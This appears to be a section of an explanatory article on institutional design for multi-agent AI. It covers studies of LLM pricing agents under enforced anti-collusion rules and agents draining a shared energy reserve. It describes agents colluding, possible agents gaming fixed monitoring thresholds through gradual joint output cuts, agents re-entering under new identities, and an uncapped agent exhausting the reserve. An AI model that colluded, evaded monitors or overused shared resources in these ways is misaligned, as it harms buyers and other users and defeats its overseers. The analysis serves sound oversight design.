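The enforced rules lowered the average tier in all six combinations. The written prohibition had mixed effects, lowering the average tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok agents but raising it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT agents. The program issued at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 governed runs. In total, it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and imposed 12 suspensions.

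### Why the measured drop may overstate the benefit

The monitoring program checked for specialisation and concentration, and the tier is calculated from the same two measures. The notices also advised firms to diversify across products, which directly lowers the tier. The results therefore show that the agents responded to the rules, but not that buyers paid less. Profits were 16% lower than with no rules, but fines were deducted from those profits and could explain part of the fall.

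Firms could also raise prices without dividing the market. In the original market, suppose each firm cuts its equilibrium quantities by about 18%, to 38.2 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 21.8 of the other. Market shares and specialisation stay the same, so the tier is 0. But total output of each product falls to 60 units and buyers pay $70, the same as under complete division. Each firm earns about $1,582, more than the competitive $1,444. A signal for sudden joint changes might catch this if the firms cut output in one step, but they could cut it gradually. The study reports no case of this, though it notes that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

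An operator that could see the quantities could also check total output, but it would have to know costs and demand to tell collusion from a weak market. It would also need the power to take a firm's profits or stop its sales. A suspended firm might return under a new name or sell somewhere else. *Institutional AI* cites a survey by Idowu and co-authors that lists changeable identities and the difficulty of attributing an outcome to particular agents as unsolved problems for such schemes.

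The comparison with the written prohibition also doesn't isolate the effect of the fines, because the enforced condition added feedback and advice as well. Sending the same notices without collecting the fines would separate these effects.

Written rules can work well in other settings. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports no violations in 384 trials when a detailed prompt prohibited agents from passing restricted files to another organisation, compared with 46 without a rule. An agent can easily tell whether it is about to send a file to an outsider, but a firm has much more difficulty telling whether its output is below the competitive level, especially when it is instructed to maximise profit.

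### A reserve that ten agents share

Rules for a shared resource have to account for how today's use affects tomorrow's supply. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies language-model agents that draw on a common energy reserve. Each agent's goal is to keep its own electricity running, and none is instructed to preserve the reserve. The paper uses the term "system-level alignment failure" for cases where individually harmless actions combine through a shared environment to cause avoidable public harm.

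Suppose a reserve holds up to 100 units and, at R units, gains 0.4 · R · (1 − R/100) units a day. It recovers fastest at 50 units, gaining 10 a day, so ten agents can each take one unit a day forever if it starts there. If each takes two, the reserve falls from 50 to 40, then to about 30, 18 and 4, and on the fifth day it cannot meet their requests. An agent that takes a second unit gets all of it, while the other nine bear most of the later shortage.

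The reserve's operator could cap withdrawals at one unit per agent per day. To set the cap, the operator would need to know the level of the reserve, how fast it recovers and how many agents use it. If an eleventh agent has access but is not subject to the cap, and takes two units a day, total use is 12 units a day. The reserve can never recover more than 10 units a day, so it runs out on the fourteenth day even though the other ten agents follow the rule.

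A fixed cap can also be too strict or too loose when conditions change, and punishing every breach may make matters worse. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues discuss shared resources such as codebases, databases and computing power in their 2026 position paper, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*. They argue that agent societies do not simply need more punishment, and they distinguish sanctions from the arrangements that make them understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. For example, cutting off an agent's energy for a week because it took one extra unit in an emergency would not be legitimate, proportionate or reversible, and might give the agent a reason to take as much as possible before the cut-off.

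The main recommendation of *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) is to test models together with the rules they operate under. A model that keeps to the cap when breaches are visible might exceed it when they are hidden, and ten copies of one model might behave differently from a mixed group. The paper also calls for systematic comparisons of institutions, because researchers still know little about how agents respond to institutional rules. It insists that people should decide the collective goals and the acceptable risks.

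Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose tests that vary the resource, the members of the group, and the methods of enforcing rules and repairing damage. For the energy reserve, such a test should include an eleventh agent that never accepted the cap.
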